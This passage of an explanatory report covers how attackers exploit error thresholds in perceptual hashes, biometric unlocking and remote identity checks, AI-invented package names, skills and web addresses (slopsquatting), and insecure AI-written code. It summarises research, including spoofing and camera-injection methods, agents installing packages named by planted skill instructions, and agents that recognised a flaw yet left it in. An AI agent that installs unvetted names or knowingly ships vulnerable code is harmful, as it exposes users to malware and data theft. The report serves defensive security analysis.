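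Some evidence is more favourable to the hashes. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found that PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and Meta's PDQ resisted attack better than earlier work had suggested when the attacker couldn't see their inner workings. The study tested ways to avoid a match and to reconstruct a picture from its hash, so it reveals little about forged matches. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) presents a way to make neural-network hashes harder to evade without retraining the networks, but leaves collision attacks, which forge matches, to future work. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends human verification wherever a match has serious consequences.

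The European Union is debating a law on detecting abuse material that could lead to the scanning of private messages. By December 1, 2026, 594 researchers had signed an open letter against such scanning, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). They warned that even without an attacker, an error rate of a few percent would expose the private material of millions of people, and that attackers could trigger false matches against innocent users. A better hash might fix the random errors, but to judge the risk from attackers, lawmakers would need to know how often forged matches get past every check, including human review.

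## Face and fingerprint unlocking: one limit for strangers, another for fakes

Apple published an error rate for accidental photo matches but not for forged ones. Android phone makers have to measure both kinds of error for face and fingerprint unlocking, and the limits for the two differ by a factor of thousands.

The false match rate measures how often a phone accepts a random stranger as its owner. Testers compare many people's faces or fingerprints with other people's stored records, and nobody tries to fool the system. The presentation attack acceptance rate, which Android calls the spoof acceptance rate, measures how often the phone accepts a fake presented to its sensor, such as a printed photo, a mask or a finger moulded from gelatin.

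Google added the spoof rate to account for active attackers, according to the Android Developers Blog (2018). The FIDO Alliance is an industry body that certifies login technology. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) describes the impostor in a false match test as someone who makes no effort and uses his own face or finger.

### The current limits

Car and aircraft makers deal with faults and attacks under separate standards, but the rules for face and fingerprint unlocking set limits for both together. The table shows the highest acceptance rates allowed by the rules for Android 17 and by version 4.1 of FIDO's requirements.

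| | Random strangers | All fakes together | Simple fakes | Harder fakes | Any one type of fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android Class 3 (strongest) | 1 in 50,000 | 7% | 7% | 20% | 40% |
| Android Class 2 | 1 in 50,000 | 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Android Class 1 | 1 in 50,000 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| FIDO login devices, higher level | 1 in 10,000 | – | – | – | 7% |
| FIDO login devices, lower level | 1 in 10,000 | – | – | – | 15% |
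| FIDO remote face checks | 1 in 10,000 | 4% | – | – | 7% |

An unskilled person can make a simple fake in less than a day with ordinary equipment, for example by printing a photo from social media. A harder fake, such as a paper mask or a gelatin finger, takes up to a week and some skill. At some FIDO levels, the laboratory tests only 25 people, too few to confirm a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. It checks for a rate of 1% instead, and the manufacturer submits its own data for the stricter figure.

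The second edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 (2023) describes how to test for presentation attacks and report the results. It sets no maximum rate of successful attacks, so a buyer can't tell from the phrase "tested to ISO 30107-3" how many fakes got through.

Android still allows weaker sensors but limits what they can do. A Class 3 sensor can unlock cryptographic keys that apps keep on the phone. A Class 2 sensor can confirm the user's identity to an app but can't unlock the app's keys, and apps can't use a Class 1 sensor. The acceptance threshold therefore depends on how much an attacker could gain by getting past the sensor.

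### Why the limit for fakes is so much higher

In Class 3, the limit for fakes is 3,500 times the limit for strangers. One reason is that very few people who pick up a phone have a fake of its owner's face or fingerprint. To make one, a thief needs a good picture or fingerprint of the owner and time to turn it into something that works. Suppose one phone thief in 1,000 does this. The two limits would then allow risks of similar size. On the first try, fakes would unlock about 7 stolen phones in 100,000, and thieves' own faces would unlock about 2.

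This argument holds for the average owner, but the full 7% applies to someone whom an attacker has singled out, or whose jealous partner has easy access to both the phone and plenty of photos.

The testers are also better at fooling phones than most thieves are. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* instructs them to look for the phone's weakest point first. They bend a printed photo at the cheeks to imitate depth, cut out the eyes so that a real person can blink behind it, vary the lighting, and move the fake around the phone in steps of 10 degrees. They then measure the success rate from the best position they found, on at least ten people with at least ten tries each. A fake counts only if the phone would accept it with spoof detection turned off. So 7% is a rate for well-made fakes used by skilled testers, and someone with a hasty printout would probably succeed less often.

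Critics still thought the limit too lenient, and in 2023 they argued that a class called "strong" should accept closer to 1% of fakes, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs*. FIDO replies to this kind of objection that manufacturers have to aim well below a limit to be confident of passing. Its laboratories try each of 14 types of fake 150 times, and a product fails at the 7% level if any type succeeds more than 10 times. A product with a true acceptance rate of exactly 7% for every type would pass each test about half the time. If the results were independent, it would pass all 14 about once in 10,000 evaluations. It would need a true rate of about 4% to have an even chance of certification.

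Android's testing gives less assurance because Android recommends enough tries for a margin of error of five percentage points, so a phone that scores 7% could have a true rate as high as 12%. A stricter limit could also make phones reject their owners more often. FIDO lets login devices reject 5% or 7% of genuine users, depending on the level, and Android recommends a rejection rate below 10%.

### How many tries an attacker gets

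These limits apply to each attempt, so an attacker's overall chance of success also depends on how many attempts the phone allows before it requires the passcode. After three failed attempts on a Class 1 or 2 sensor, the phone must require the passcode or a Class 3 sensor. Class 3 sensors may allow up to twenty failed attempts. The table applies the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, to a phone that only just meets its limits.

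| | Tries | Stranger gets in | Attacker with a fake gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 3 | 20 | 0.04% | 77% |
| Class 3, if the maker allows only five | 5 | 0.01% | 30% |
| Class 2 | 3 | 0.006% | 49% |
| Class 1 | 3 | 0.006% | 66% |

If the tries are independent, the strongest class gives an attacker the best chance, because it can allow many more tries. Cutting the limit from twenty tries to five would reduce that chance from 77% to 30%. To get the same reduction with twenty tries, the maker would have to lower the sensor's spoof rate from 7% to about 1.8%. Android strongly recommends a pause of at least 30 seconds after five failures, but this only delays a thief who has taken the phone home.

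The tries may not be independent, however. A FIDO test makes 150 tries with each type of fake, ten for each of 15 people. A product can pass at 7% if one person's fake works every time and the other fourteen never work. The phone would then be safe for those fourteen people however many tries an attacker had, but the retry limit would not protect the fifteenth. If instead every fake had a one-in-fifteen chance of working on each try, five tries would get an attacker into 29% of the phones. Published rates would be more useful if they came with the number of people whose fakes ever worked.

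Android also requires Class 3 phones to ask for the passcode at least every 72 hours, and phones in the weaker classes at least every 24. A harder fake can take up to a week to make, so a thief who starts making one after stealing the phone may finish too late. An attacker who prepares the fake beforehand avoids this problem.

### Fakes that are not on the list

Both sets of rules name the fakes that testers have to try, which makes the results easier to interpret than a general claim of security. A buyer knows, for example, that a 7% rate covers printed photos and paper masks. But FIDO doesn't require tests with expert fakes, such as silicone masks and 3D-printed faces, so a phone that rejects every paper mask might still accept every silicone one.

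The lists also go out of date. FIDO did not add deepfake videos shown to the camera on a screen until August 2023. Android acknowledges that its face tests use copies of the owner's face, so they would miss attacks that use LEDs or artificial patterns resembling nobody in particular. It knows of no such attacks that work against depth-sensing cameras but thinks researchers could plausibly find some. If they did, the measured rate could stay at 7% while the real rate rose to almost 100%.

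### When the attacker controls the camera

Banks and other services often check new customers remotely by comparing a selfie with the photo on an identity document. These systems vary widely in quality. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that four systems stopped every fake in a test by the US Department of Homeland Security. The median error rate on photos and screens was 2%, but one system's was 88%. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that the best of 18 systems in the department's next round accepted no fakes.

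Even the false match rate is less reassuring here. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the median system made about 11 times as many false matches between demographically similar people as between random ones. A fraudster with many stolen identity documents can use the one whose photo looks most like him, whereas someone who steals a phone usually can't choose an owner who resembles him.

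An impostor can also bypass the camera. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes how he replaces the real camera with software that poses as one, and feeds it a recording or a live face swap, in which his own movements drive someone else's face. In a 2025 talk, the editor of the European standard on such injection attacks explained that they appeal to attackers because good detectors easily notice a screen held up to a camera, while an injected video involves no screen and loses little or no image quality (Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*).

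Android requires Class 2 and 3 phones to prevent anyone from inserting a false image, even someone who has taken over the operating system. A bank can't make its customers' laptops meet the same standard. A fraudster targeting the bank also needs only a photo of the victim, rather than the victim's phone, and can work from anywhere.

Standards bodies have been slow to cover injection. ISO/IEC 30107-3 excludes it because the standard covers only attacks at the camera or sensor. For remote checks, the FIDO Alliance requires manufacturers to document their protections against injection, and the laboratory checks the documents without attacking the system. The European specification, CEN/TS 18099, published in November 2024, includes test attacks. According to Carta, the laboratory looks for an attack that gets through, tries to reproduce it, and rates it. The test aims to find out whether any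 usable attack exists, which suits injection better than a percentage does, because a fraudster can repeat whatever works. A worldwide version, ISO/IEC 25456, was still under development in July 2026, according to the identity-checking company Persona (2026).

Few public measurements exist. Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026), in *X-rated Compliance Theater*, tested ten services that estimate a visitor's age from a selfie for adult websites in Europe. The test material ranged from photos and face filters to deepfakes and video-game characters. Showing this material to the camera on a screen fooled five services within three tries, and feeding it in through software that imitates a phone fooled nine.

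That 90% is a share of services, so it isn't comparable with a limit of 7% of tries. Age checks are also easier to fool, because the attacker only has to look like an adult, not like a particular person. Two services that compared a selfie with an identity document detected the injected video. But Lavermicocca and colleagues found that an attacker could automate the successful attacks, so each further attempt would take very little effort.

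In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against live face swaps. Their system prompts the user to turn their head, smile or cover part of their face, in random order, and checks the image for flaws. Six volunteers attacked it through a virtual camera with two publicly available face-swap programs. The system accepted 2 of 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few attacks, the true acceptance rate could be nearly 10%, and the count excludes sessions that timed out.

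One challenge, covering part of the face, seems to have backfired. The underlying detector was worse at recognising swaps by one of the programs, FaceFusion, when users did this than when they sat still. Firc and colleagues suspect the cause is a FaceFusion feature that keeps hands in front of the face looking natural, but they did not test the program without it. Earlier researchers had found this kind of challenge effective against older tools, so a service that chose its challenges from those results could be relying on one that attackers have since learned to handle.

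The vendor iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* reports a better result, with no successful injections in 40 days of independent testing and 1.3% of genuine users rejected. Services that check identities remotely need rates far below FIDO's 4% limit for fakes. FIDO allows five tries per check, so at 4% per try an attacker would get through for about 18% of identities. On a phone, that would be a serious risk to one owner at a time. Online, someone with 1,000 stolen identities could open about 185 accounts, because each identity gets its own five tries.

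To limit the fraudster to about one account, the service would need an attack success rate of roughly 0.02% per try, which is 200 times stricter than FIDO's 4% limit and close to its 0.01% limit for random strangers. The service could instead limit tries across all identities, for example by blocking a device after five failures, but then it would have to recognise the attacker when he returned with a different device and name.

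## Invented package names and web addresses that attackers register

To get past a face check, an impostor has to present a fake to a particular phone or bank. Some errors by AI models instead direct victims to the attacker, so he doesn't have to approach each target himself.

Programmers build most software out of packages, bundles of ready-made code that they download from public registries. Python programmers mostly use PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use npm. To download a package, a programmer types an install command and the package's name. A language model that writes code must name the packages the code needs, and sometimes it makes up a plausible name that nobody has registered. The installation then fails with a "not found" error, and the programmer loses a minute or two.

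But anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. Once an attacker has registered a package under the invented name, anyone who follows the model's answer installs the attacker's code, which can steal passwords and access keys. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. The model's failure rate hasn't changed, but the error now does far more harm than wasting a minute or two.

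In *npx Confusion*, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido describes running a command from a project's documentation and getting an error because the package didn't exist. If someone had registered the name, npm would have asked whether to install the package without indicating whether it was safe. Eriksen wrote that he "would've just hit y" and that "everyone does."

### How often models invent names

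*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study to measure how often models invent package names. The researchers had 16 models, released between mid-2023 and mid-2024, write 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. When the researchers reran prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of those names appeared in every rerun.

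Aleksandr Churilov, an independent researcher, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The November 2026 version of Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* covers 199,840 answers and checks the names against the live registries.

| | Share of package mentions that are invented | Share of answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
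| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

These rates are close to those of the better commercial models of 2024, and DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, no longer stands out. The ranking depends on the unit used. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. Churilov did not test AI agents that can look up a package before recommending it. Such agents may make far fewer of these errors.

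Smaller models invent package names much more often. Djire, Barr and colleagues asked eight small open models to recommend packages in four programming languages (*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Each model invented between 16% and 48% of the names it gave.

Some published rates of invented package names are too high. Djire and colleagues point out that earlier studies counted Python's built-in modules as inventions because they aren't in any registry. In their tests, this error added as much as 9.4 percentage points to the Python rate. Earlier versions of Churilov's study overstated every model's rate by about a fifth, partly because a package and the module inside it can have different names. For example, a program that correctly imports "cv2" needs the package "opencv-python".

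### Why repetition matters more than the average

A slopsquatter has to choose names before the victim asks the model. Suppose two models each mention 100,000 packages. The first invents 5% of them but never the same name twice, so a name that an attacker has seen and registered won't come up again. The second invents only 1%, or 1,000, but 500 of those are the same name. An attacker who registers that name could catch 500 installations, so the second model is much more dangerous even though it invents names one-fifth as often.

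The models Churilov tested are more like the second one. All five invented the same 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. The table uses Churilov's counts to compare these names with the rest.

| | Different names | Times mentioned | Mentions per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented by all five models | 104 | 2,699 | 26 |
| Invented by one to four models | 2,178 | 3,664 | 1.7 |

Fewer than 5% of the invented names account for 42% of their mentions. An attacker who registers one of these names can reach customers of four AI companies. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same mistakes from the same tutorials and forum posts. If so, no single company could remove the mistakes from all the models.

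Churilov estimates that a sweep of this size costs about $1,160 in model fees, or roughly 50 cents for each invented name, and uploading packages is free. The attacker can search for as long as he likes without alerting a victim, as can someone testing forged photos against NeuralHash. A phone locks after a few wrong faces, but no similar limit applies to the number of searches an attacker can run.

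Attackers can't register every repeated name, and the average error rate doesn't show which ones they can. Claude Haiku 4.5 once wrote code that required a package called "@opentelemetry/auto", which doesn't exist. The part before the slash belongs to a project that already publishes 170 packages under it, and nobody else can publish there. Four of the 104 names have this kind of protection. When Churilov sent an earlier version of the list to PyPI, its security team reported that its rules left 41 of the Python names open to registration. Socket, a security company, judged 12 of the 18 JavaScript names to be open.

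AI agents make similar mistakes with other kinds of downloads. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) examines "skills", files of instructions that extend what an agent can do. Models repeated some invented skill names in up to 7.8 out of 10 tries, and in one experiment the 500 most common invented names accounted for 57% of the invented recommendations. The researchers then published a harmless skill under a name that the coding agent Claude Code regularly invented. When they gave Claude Code the original prompt and told it to install its own recommendation, it found and installed their skill.

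*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes an even more predictable error. A project's address on the code-sharing site GitHub includes its owner's name, but users often tell a coding assistant only the project's name. For 92% of recently popular projects, the underlying models made up the owner. Some of these invented addresses were available to register, and coding assistants did download from invented addresses. The 92% is a share of projects, so it isn't comparable with Churilov's 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions. A popular new project is a good target for an attacker because many people will ask for it by name in the same few weeks.

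### An invented package in 237 repositories

An invented name can spread even if no model ever repeats it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (2026), Eriksen traced the package name "react-codeshift" to a GitHub upload on October 17, 2025. The upload contained 47 model-written skills that apparently had no human review, and at least two of them included instructions for agents to run the package, which had never existed. The name seems to combine the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

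Other people copied the skills, mostly by duplicating the whole project. One user added them to more than 30 of their own projects, and someone translated them into Japanese. The name appeared in 237 GitHub repositories by January 14, 2026, when Eriksen registered it to keep attackers from taking it.

Eriksen's package was an empty placeholder and harmed no one. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for a new package because security scanners and mirror sites fetch everything. Such downloads usually stop after that, but react-codeshift kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills, which is a reasonable inference, though download counts don't show who is downloading.

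The 237 repositories all contain the same mistake, which people copied, so a test that asked models the same question again might never have found it. Models had earlier kept recommending a Python package called "huggingface-cli" before it existed. Durnas writes in another Aikido article, *What is Slopsquatting?*, that the researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package under that name in early 2024, and it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the incorrect install command into the instructions for one of its projects.

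### Whether attackers are using the names

Churilov's study also gives the best public estimate of how often someone registers an invented name. Of the 2,282 names, people had registered 25 within about six months. One contained malware, which npm removed, another was an empty package, and a third was a placeholder whose publisher said it was reserving the name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so the number of attacks could be from one to 23.

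Churilov's list of names that all five models invented was public by mistake from April 30 to November 7, 2026, which made it possible to test whether publishing such a list attracts attackers. During that time, people registered one of the 104 names on the list (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 other names (1.1%). In a stricter comparison of similar names, they registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones.

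Publishing the list had no detectable effect, but the test was small and could reliably have detected only a large increase, from about 1% to 10.5%. The archived copy of the list had 20 downloads, so perhaps no attacker saw it. The result does not justify publishing such lists.

The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. The registries had removed the malware, and npm had put placeholders on its 13 names so that nobody could reuse them. This history doesn't prove that criminals are studying AI output, because the attackers may have been typosquatters, who register misspellings of popular packages and wait for people to make a typing error. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 54 are one edit away from a real package. A programmer who follows the model's advice gets the same malware whichever way the attacker chose the name.

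Other reports also leave it unclear whether attackers deliberately chose names that AI models invent. Durnas describes a malicious package called "unused-imports", a shortened form of the real "eslint-plugin-unused-imports", that was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February. Durnas thinks slopsquatting is already happening but concedes that Aikido can't prove what the attackers intended. In August 2026, someone published hundreds of malicious npm packages. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* uses the term in its title, but the article says the names might instead have been randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counts 846 components in the same campaign.

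None of these cases shows the whole chain, in which a criminal picks a name because models invent it and then infects someone who trusted the model. But the experiments with harmless packages leave little doubt that the attack would work. A company setting a threshold should probably treat slopsquatting as a proven method that few attackers have clearly used so far. A single registration could quickly make a popular invented name dangerous.

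### Invented web addresses

Models also invent web addresses, and criminals can register those too. Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026, calls such addresses phantom domains. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells protection against them.

Researchers gave two small commercial models 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and collected 2.1 million web addresses. About 37% did not lead to a working site, and another 0.6% led to sites that security systems had already classed as malicious. The researchers designed their prompts to exploit known weaknesses in language models, so these figures are not failure rates for everyday use.

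Unit 42 says the models invented about 250,000 domains that anyone could still register. That number is hard to reconcile with Unit 42's own breakdown, in which only about 87,600 of the dead addresses were on unregistered domains. The rest were made-up pages or subdomains on domains that someone already owned, where an outsider can't set up a site.

The researchers then watched for new registrations and described six cases. In one, the models produced 13 addresses on March 8, 2026, all on a domain that resembled the one for a national postal service's online marketplace. A criminal registered the domain 23 days later and used it to collect card details and identity documents. In another, the gap was 51 days, and the site offered a malicious Android app that imitated a postal service's app.

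Unit 42 presents these cases as evidence that attackers are exploiting the models' inventions. The timing is also consistent with the simpler explanation that criminals and models arrived at the same addresses independently. Criminals have long registered addresses that combine a brand with a word like "login" or "business", and a model trained on real addresses will produce the same combinations. One criminal registered a fake address for a bank in the United Arab Emirates 11 months before Unit 42's models generated it. The criminal behind the marketplace site used an AI coding assistant, but the logs that Unit 42 describes show it copying shop pages and writing software, not suggesting the address. Unit 42 does not identify any victim who reached one of the sites through a chatbot.

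The cases are better evidence that criminals and models come up with the same names independently. This still puts users at risk, because a model can send them to a phishing site even if the site's owner never considered language models. Unit 42 doesn't report how many of the invented domains criminals registered, so its findings can't be compared with Churilov's 1%.

### Checking that the package exists

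The usual advice is to check that a package exists before installing it. This works very well against random errors. If a model invents a name that nobody has registered, the check finds no such package, and the programmer or agent can stop.

A check that a package exists in the registry will approve an invented name once an attacker registers it. Registering the package is the attack itself, so the attacker doesn't need to find a gap in the check. The CRC in WEP failed similarly, because anyone who could alter a message could also supply a matching checksum.

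A model can also suggest a package that exists but is the wrong one, without any attack. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that researchers had given as examples of model inventions, and PyPI had a package for each. One was "tabula", which models suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. That package dates from 2012 and formats text tables, and the correct package for PDF files is "tabula-py".

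Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tried to catch such cases by checking a package's details as well as whether it exists. Their detector flagged 179 of 823 names as suspicious. About half of these were already on PyPI, so an existence check would have approved them. Many were probably harmless. The name "pil" alone accounts for 36 of the flags, and it is the import name of Pillow, a popular image package. The detector also relied mostly on how many maintainers a package had and whether it linked to GitHub. An attacker who knew this could add a second maintainer account and a GitHub link.

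A package's age is harder to fake. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a name as invented if someone first registered it after the model's training data ends, because the model can't have learned about it. An installer could apply the same rule and reject any package registered after that date. This would stop a slopsquatter who reacts to the current model's mistakes, but it would also block legitimate new packages. The protection might not last, because a later model could repeat the same mistake, and by then the attacker's package would be old enough to pass.

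### Changing the model or restricting its output

Developers can also try to stop the model from inventing names. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) had a model write code, checked its package names against a registry, and retrained the model to make real names more likely and invented ones less likely. They repeated this cycle, which cut the rate of invented names by 88% with little effect on the model's scores on standard coding tests.

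An 88% cut would reduce a 5% rate to 0.6%, which is worthwhile when nobody is attacking. Against an attacker, its value depends on whether he can predict the names that remain. The method also relies on the registry to determine which names are real, so if an attacker registers an invented name before training, the system labels it as real and trains the model to recommend it more often. Churilov's results suggest that this would affect only about 1% of names after six months, though an attacker who knew a company used the method could register many more on purpose.

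*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) blocks invented package names as the model writes. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each from many candidates. After the model writes an install command, PackMonitor removes every candidate that can't lead to a name on an approved list, and it lets the name end only when the name matches an entry in full. On five open models, this reduced the share of invented names to zero and added between about 0.06 and 0.6 seconds per answer.

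Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this zero rate is relative to their list of package names, which came from PyPI. Their example is a model that tries to install "google-protobuf", which wasn't on the list. If an attacker registered that name, it would enter the list at the next update. PackMonitor would then let the model recommend the attacker's package, and the measured rate of invented names would still be zero.

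A company can avoid this by writing its own list of reviewed packages. An attacker would then have to take over an approved package or persuade the reviewer to add a malicious one, which is much harder than registering a name. Programmers, however, have to wait for approval whenever they need a new package. The model may also still pick the wrong package from the list or write flawed code around the right one. Liu and colleagues tested only Python install commands in chat answers, but files that list a project's packages would need the same protection.

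The best defence in ordinary use may not be the best one under attack. Djire and colleagues compared seven methods. With ordinary prompts, greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, gave the best average balance between reducing invented names and keeping recommendations useful. It lowered the average rate of invented names from 29.7% to 25.6%. But greedy decoding also tends to give the same answer to the same prompt each time, so the remaining errors are repeatable, which helps slopsquatters.

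The researchers then put made-up package names into the prompts, as might happen if a programmer pasted text from a malicious tutorial. This raised the rate of invented names by up to 45 percentage points. The methods that worked best on these prompts gave the model information from the registry or had it review its own answer. With ordinary prompts, supplying registry information had raised the rate for JavaScript by an average of 12.7 points, so a company that ran only the ordinary test might have rejected one of the better defences against an attacker. Neither test included an attacker who had registered the names.

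Predictable errors can also help defenders. A registry can run the same $1,160 sweep and block the names that models invent most often, as PyPI and npm already do with some risky names. In Churilov's test, blocking the 104 names that all five models invented would have made 42% of the mentions of invented names useless to an attacker. The models would have been wrong just as often, but attempts to install the blocked names would have failed.

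## AI-written code: passing tests and withstanding attack

A program that uses only genuine packages can still be easy to attack. Programmers mostly judge AI-written code by functional tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. These tests measure reliability in a benign setting, because they use inputs the designers intended, while an attacker tries inputs that nobody intended.

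Suppose a company asks an AI model to write a web page on which customers can look up their invoices. When a customer opens invoice 1041, the page sends this query to the database:

`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = 1041`

The tests confirm that the customer gets invoice 1041, that a number nobody has used produces an error message, and that a visitor who hasn't logged in sees nothing. The page passes them all. It will also work for every honest customer, because they only click on links to their own invoices. But a customer who changes 1041 to 1042 in the browser's address bar gets someone else's invoice, and with a short script he could download every invoice the company has issued. The query needs one more condition, with the number of the customer who is logged in:

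`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = 1041 AND customer = 77`

Both versions give honest customers the same results, so testing with honest requests cannot distinguish them. The first version has a failure rate of zero and an attack success rate of 100% per invoice.

### Benchmarks that attack the code

Several research groups now test whether the same AI-written code both works and withstands attack. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to write backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and answer requests. They combined 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks to get 392 tasks. Each program first had to pass functional tests. The researchers then ran attacks written by security experts for that application, such as requests that make it reveal a private file, and searched the program's database for badly protected passwords.

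OpenAI's o1 did best on the functional tests, passing them on 60% of the tasks. The attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs, and no model's programs both worked and withstood the attacks in more than 35% of the tasks. That percentage is an upper limit on secure, working programs, because those that withstood the attacks may have flaws for which nobody wrote an attack.

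Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested coding agents on changes to large existing projects. They chose features that a programmer had originally written with a security flaw and that someone had later fixed. They went back to the version before the fix, deleted the feature, and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. The resulting benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks. The agent with the best score on the functional tests, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57% of the tasks but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%, despite a general reminder to consider security.

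One task involved the function that checks passwords in Django, a framework for building websites. The agent's version gave the right answer every time, so it would pass a functional test that checks only the answer. But it answered immediately if an account had no usable password, while the secure version runs a dummy check so that every answer takes about the same time. By timing the responses, an attacker could work out which usernames exist and then target those people.

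Newer models do better. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) ran both benchmarks on current models. The closed commercial models wrote working, secure programs for 56% to 59% of the BaxBench tasks, compared with at most 35% in early 2025. On SusVibes, the leading agents still wrote code that worked but was insecure for about four tasks in ten.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turns 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages into 450 tasks. Each vulnerability gives three tasks, in which an agent must write the affected function, the whole file, or a large part of the project. The instructions did not mention security. Six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The most secure, Claude Fable 5, passed both the functional and the security tests on 25.1%.

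In one task, the agents had to write a tool that imports data from an uploaded archive. Kimi K3 wrote 207 lines of code, ran 33 checks of its own, and fixed a problem they revealed with corrupted archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. It read the uploaded files with a standard function that can also create new program objects specified in a file, which an attacker can abuse. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safe version of the function, which handles an honest user's archive the same way, and passed every test.

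Wu and colleagues then repeated the test on four of the agents, adding one sentence that asked for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
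| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

The reminder reduced the share of GPT-5.6-Sol's working programs with a flaw from 72% to 47%. The functional scores barely changed, so someone who looked only at those would miss the improvement.

The agents did best on memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list, which careful programmers routinely prevent. The six agents' combined rate of secure code was 34.3% for these errors. The agents did worst on flaws that reveal information to the wrong people, with a combined rate of 0.7%. To avoid those flaws, an agent has to work out who should see what, because the instructions don't specify it, and the reminder helped little.

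Every task comes from a place where a real project once had a vulnerability, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder cases, so the results don't show that three-quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. They are better evidence that a high functional score is a poor indicator of security.

Different models also seem to leave many of the same holes. If the six agents had failed independently, at least one of them would have written working and secure code for about 76% of the tasks, but at least one did so for only 44%. As with the 104 package names that five models all invented, an attacker who learns a typical mistake may be able to use it against code written by several companies' models.

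### Flaws in vibe-coded applications

Benchmarks can't show how often such flaws reach the public, so *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examines programs that were already online. In vibe coding, a user describes a program in ordinary language and an AI agent does nearly all the work. The researchers collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, using either Claude Code or Lovable, a platform for building applications. They picked 200 at random from the 984 web applications that anyone could visit.

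Four automated audits of each application produced 11,150 reports, which the researchers reduced to 2,125 possible flaws by merging duplicates. An AI agent tried to confirm each one, partly by sending harmless requests to the live site, and two of the researchers reviewed those that remained. They accepted 1,186 as exploitable and rated about two-thirds of these high or critical in severity. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one exploitable flaw.

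The most common type was broken access control, as in the invoice example, and it affected 64% of the applications. Another application's login code looked up the email address that a visitor entered and logged them in without checking the password. According to a comment in the code, the check would be added once the database had somewhere to store passwords. Honest users could log in as expected, but anyone who knew a user's email address could also log in as that user.

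Deng and colleagues also tested how easily the mistakes recur. For 70 of the flaws, they restored the code to its earlier state and had an agent write the same feature again, three times under each of eight conditions.

| Condition | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Short request, mid-range model | 25.7% |
| Same request, weaker model | 39.5% |
| Same request, stronger model | 26.2% |
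| Request to review the changes | 23.8% |
| Request for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Added security instructions for the agent | 11.9% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% |

The detailed request produced the worst results, apparently because the agent followed it more literally and used less of its own judgement. In 90 of the 434 runs where the agent reintroduced a flaw, it had recognised the danger but left the flaw in, often with a warning or a comment.

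The 91% is the share of applications with an exploitable flaw, and doesn't measure how many attackers have tried to exploit one. Some of these applications may hold nothing worth stealing. The study also didn't compare them with similar applications written by human programmers, who make such mistakes too.

### Comparison with human programmers

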